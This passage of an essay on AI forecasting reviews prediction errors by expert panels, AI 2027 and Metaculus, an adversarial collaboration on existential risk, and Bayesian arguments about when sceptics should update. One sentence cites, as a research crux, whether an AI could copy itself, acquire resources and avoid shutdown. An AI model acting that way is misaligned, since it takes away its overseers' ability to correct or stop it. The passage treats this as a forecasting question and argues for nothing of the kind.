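Forecasters have recently made errors in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The panel's questions have covered 80% time horizons and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard competitive-programming problems. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

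People who follow AI closely have made the same mistake. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 90% chance that agents would manage software tasks of eight hours or more, at a 50% success rate, by the end of March 2027. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark about a year early. The forecast was right, but the forecasters were already so confident that this should barely raise their confidence. How early it happened is more informative than the fact that it happened by the deadline.

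A forecaster writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) soon found that a January time-horizon forecast was too low. The same forecaster also reviewed a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new theorems, that prediction seemed to have failed too, but on a closer look the result was more ambiguous, because an unexpected achievement is harder to score than an unexpected number.

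Proponents of very fast progress have made inaccurate predictions too. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the scenario predicted for April 2027, 24 months after its publication, would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028. One of the measures, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, lagged far behind the others. The project said this was mostly because it had since changed its estimate of the measure's starting value. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025 held up better than its numbers.

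Forecasts on Metaculus have moved later as well. At the end of 2024 the median date for the first general AI system was about 2031. By July 2026 it was October 2032, so the expected wait was still about six years. But the question also requires the system to assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics can delay the date however quickly software improves. The later date could therefore be right even if the trend in time horizons is faster.

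The panel underestimated performance on tests, while *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly several kinds of progress would arrive together. Someone who expected benchmark scores to rise quickly and the consequences to follow more slowly has so far done better than either.

### How much disagreement near-term evidence can remove

People who disagree about AI may agree on what the next few years will look like. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024), in which opponents work together to find evidence that would bring their views closer.

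The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI, who were experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts.

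For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe about the risk if they learned it. The institute could then calculate how much of the gap the answer would close on average. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Its answer was expected to close the gap by about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

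Some results could still matter even if the average is one point. A result that had a 10% chance of occurring and closed half the gap would also remove one point on average. The study had few participants, and they were guessing how they would react to events they had not yet seen. Even so, it is a good reason not to expect a time-horizon forecast for 2028 to settle an argument about 2100.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period, the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the world could change that much, which depends partly on trends, but also on how institutions and economies respond.

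### When holding firm is reasonable

A sceptic can reasonably keep their view when the new evidence doesn't bear on their doubt, when both sides expected it, or when it is too noisy to distinguish between their views. Their position is stronger if they said beforehand that such evidence wouldn't change their mind.

A low base rate of success is another good reason for caution, but only at the start. Suppose, as Caplan does, that 5% of heavily promoted technologies deliver what people promise. Suppose also that an early success like GPT-4's happens with 90% of those that deliver and 10% of those that don't. One such success should raise the probability that a technology will deliver from 5% to 32%, and a second, independent one should raise it to 81%. A reader of Caplan objected that someone who always predicts failure will be right at least 95% of the time and miss every important technology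 until it is obvious. That is a fair criticism of people who return to 5% after each success, but not of Caplan, who changed his forecast at once.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini urges wide margins of error. He avoids deeply technical arguments because he suspects that most people decide what to believe first and look for evidence afterwards. Wide margins make it possible to learn from evidence. Evidence that is 20 times as probable if a trend will last as if it won't raises a 10% estimate to 69%, but a 0.1% estimate to only 2%. Someone who starts that low has almost no way to find out that they were wrong, and the same is true of a proponent who starts at 99.9%.

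Choosing a bad milestone is a different kind of mistake. On the market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of two people who had bet on slow progress explained that when choosing the terms, they hadn't noticed that past trends already implied they would lose unless progress slowed a lot. A sceptic in that position has learned that the milestone was easier than they thought, and should also ask what else they would have predicted differently if they had extended the trend first.

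### Redefining intelligence after each success

One of the most common complaints about sceptics is that they say a task requires intelligence until a machine does it. According to a reader of Caplan's post about GPT-4, sceptics point out that AI can answer exam question A but not the harder question B, and forget that six months earlier it couldn't answer A either. The reader thought people were running out of harder questions to ask.

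Sceptics reply that a program's success can show that the test was bad. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once expected that a program able to beat any person at chess would need general intelligence, but chess programs turned out not to need it. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, a reader complained that Ruthenis would change his mind only when language models had already become AGI. Another reader defended him, arguing that people have repeatedly mistaken narrow tasks for ones that need general intelligence, so the tests that remain are bound to be close to AGI itself. The second reader accepted the awkward consequence that nobody may see AGI coming until the last moment.

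Both sides are partly right, and a calculation shows how to divide the credit. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that a task requires general intelligence and gives a 5% chance that a new model has it. A generally intelligent model would certainly pass. If the task doesn't require general intelligence after all, a model without it has a 50% chance of passing. The model passes. The chance of a pass was 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 14.5%, so the sceptic should now give

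0.05 / 0.145 = 34%

to the view that the model is generally intelligent. They should also cut their confidence that the task required general intelligence from 80% to 28%. Most of the surprise counts against the test, as the sceptics say, but the estimate for the model should still rise almost sevenfold. A sceptic who blames only the test has done half the update.

The sceptic's choice of tests has also become less credible. Someone who was 80% sure that each of four tests required intelligence, and then saw systems they still consider unintelligent pass all four, has little reason to be 80% sure about a fifth.

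Some sceptics keep the test but change what they are judging. After AI systems did well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, people argued over whether to credit the language model alone or the model together with the software around it. The distinction helps in predicting whether larger models will keep improving, but it is a poor reason to deny that the whole system solved the puzzles. An opponent joked that, by the same standard, people never went to the Moon, because they needed organisations and science to get there.

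A commenter at METR challenged anyone who thinks that language models have a fixed limit to write a test that models won't pass until someone makes a crucial discovery. The commenter added that people keep trying and the models keep passing every year. A sceptic replied that these tests are easy to train for because they are easy to score, and proposed three harder ones: playing new games against average people, finding and completing jobs on freelance sites without help, and enrolling in a remote university and trying to graduate. The commenter agreed that the lack of such tests was a real limitation and wanted to measure the first two. If the two of them also agreed on a date and a pass mark, the results could count against either side.
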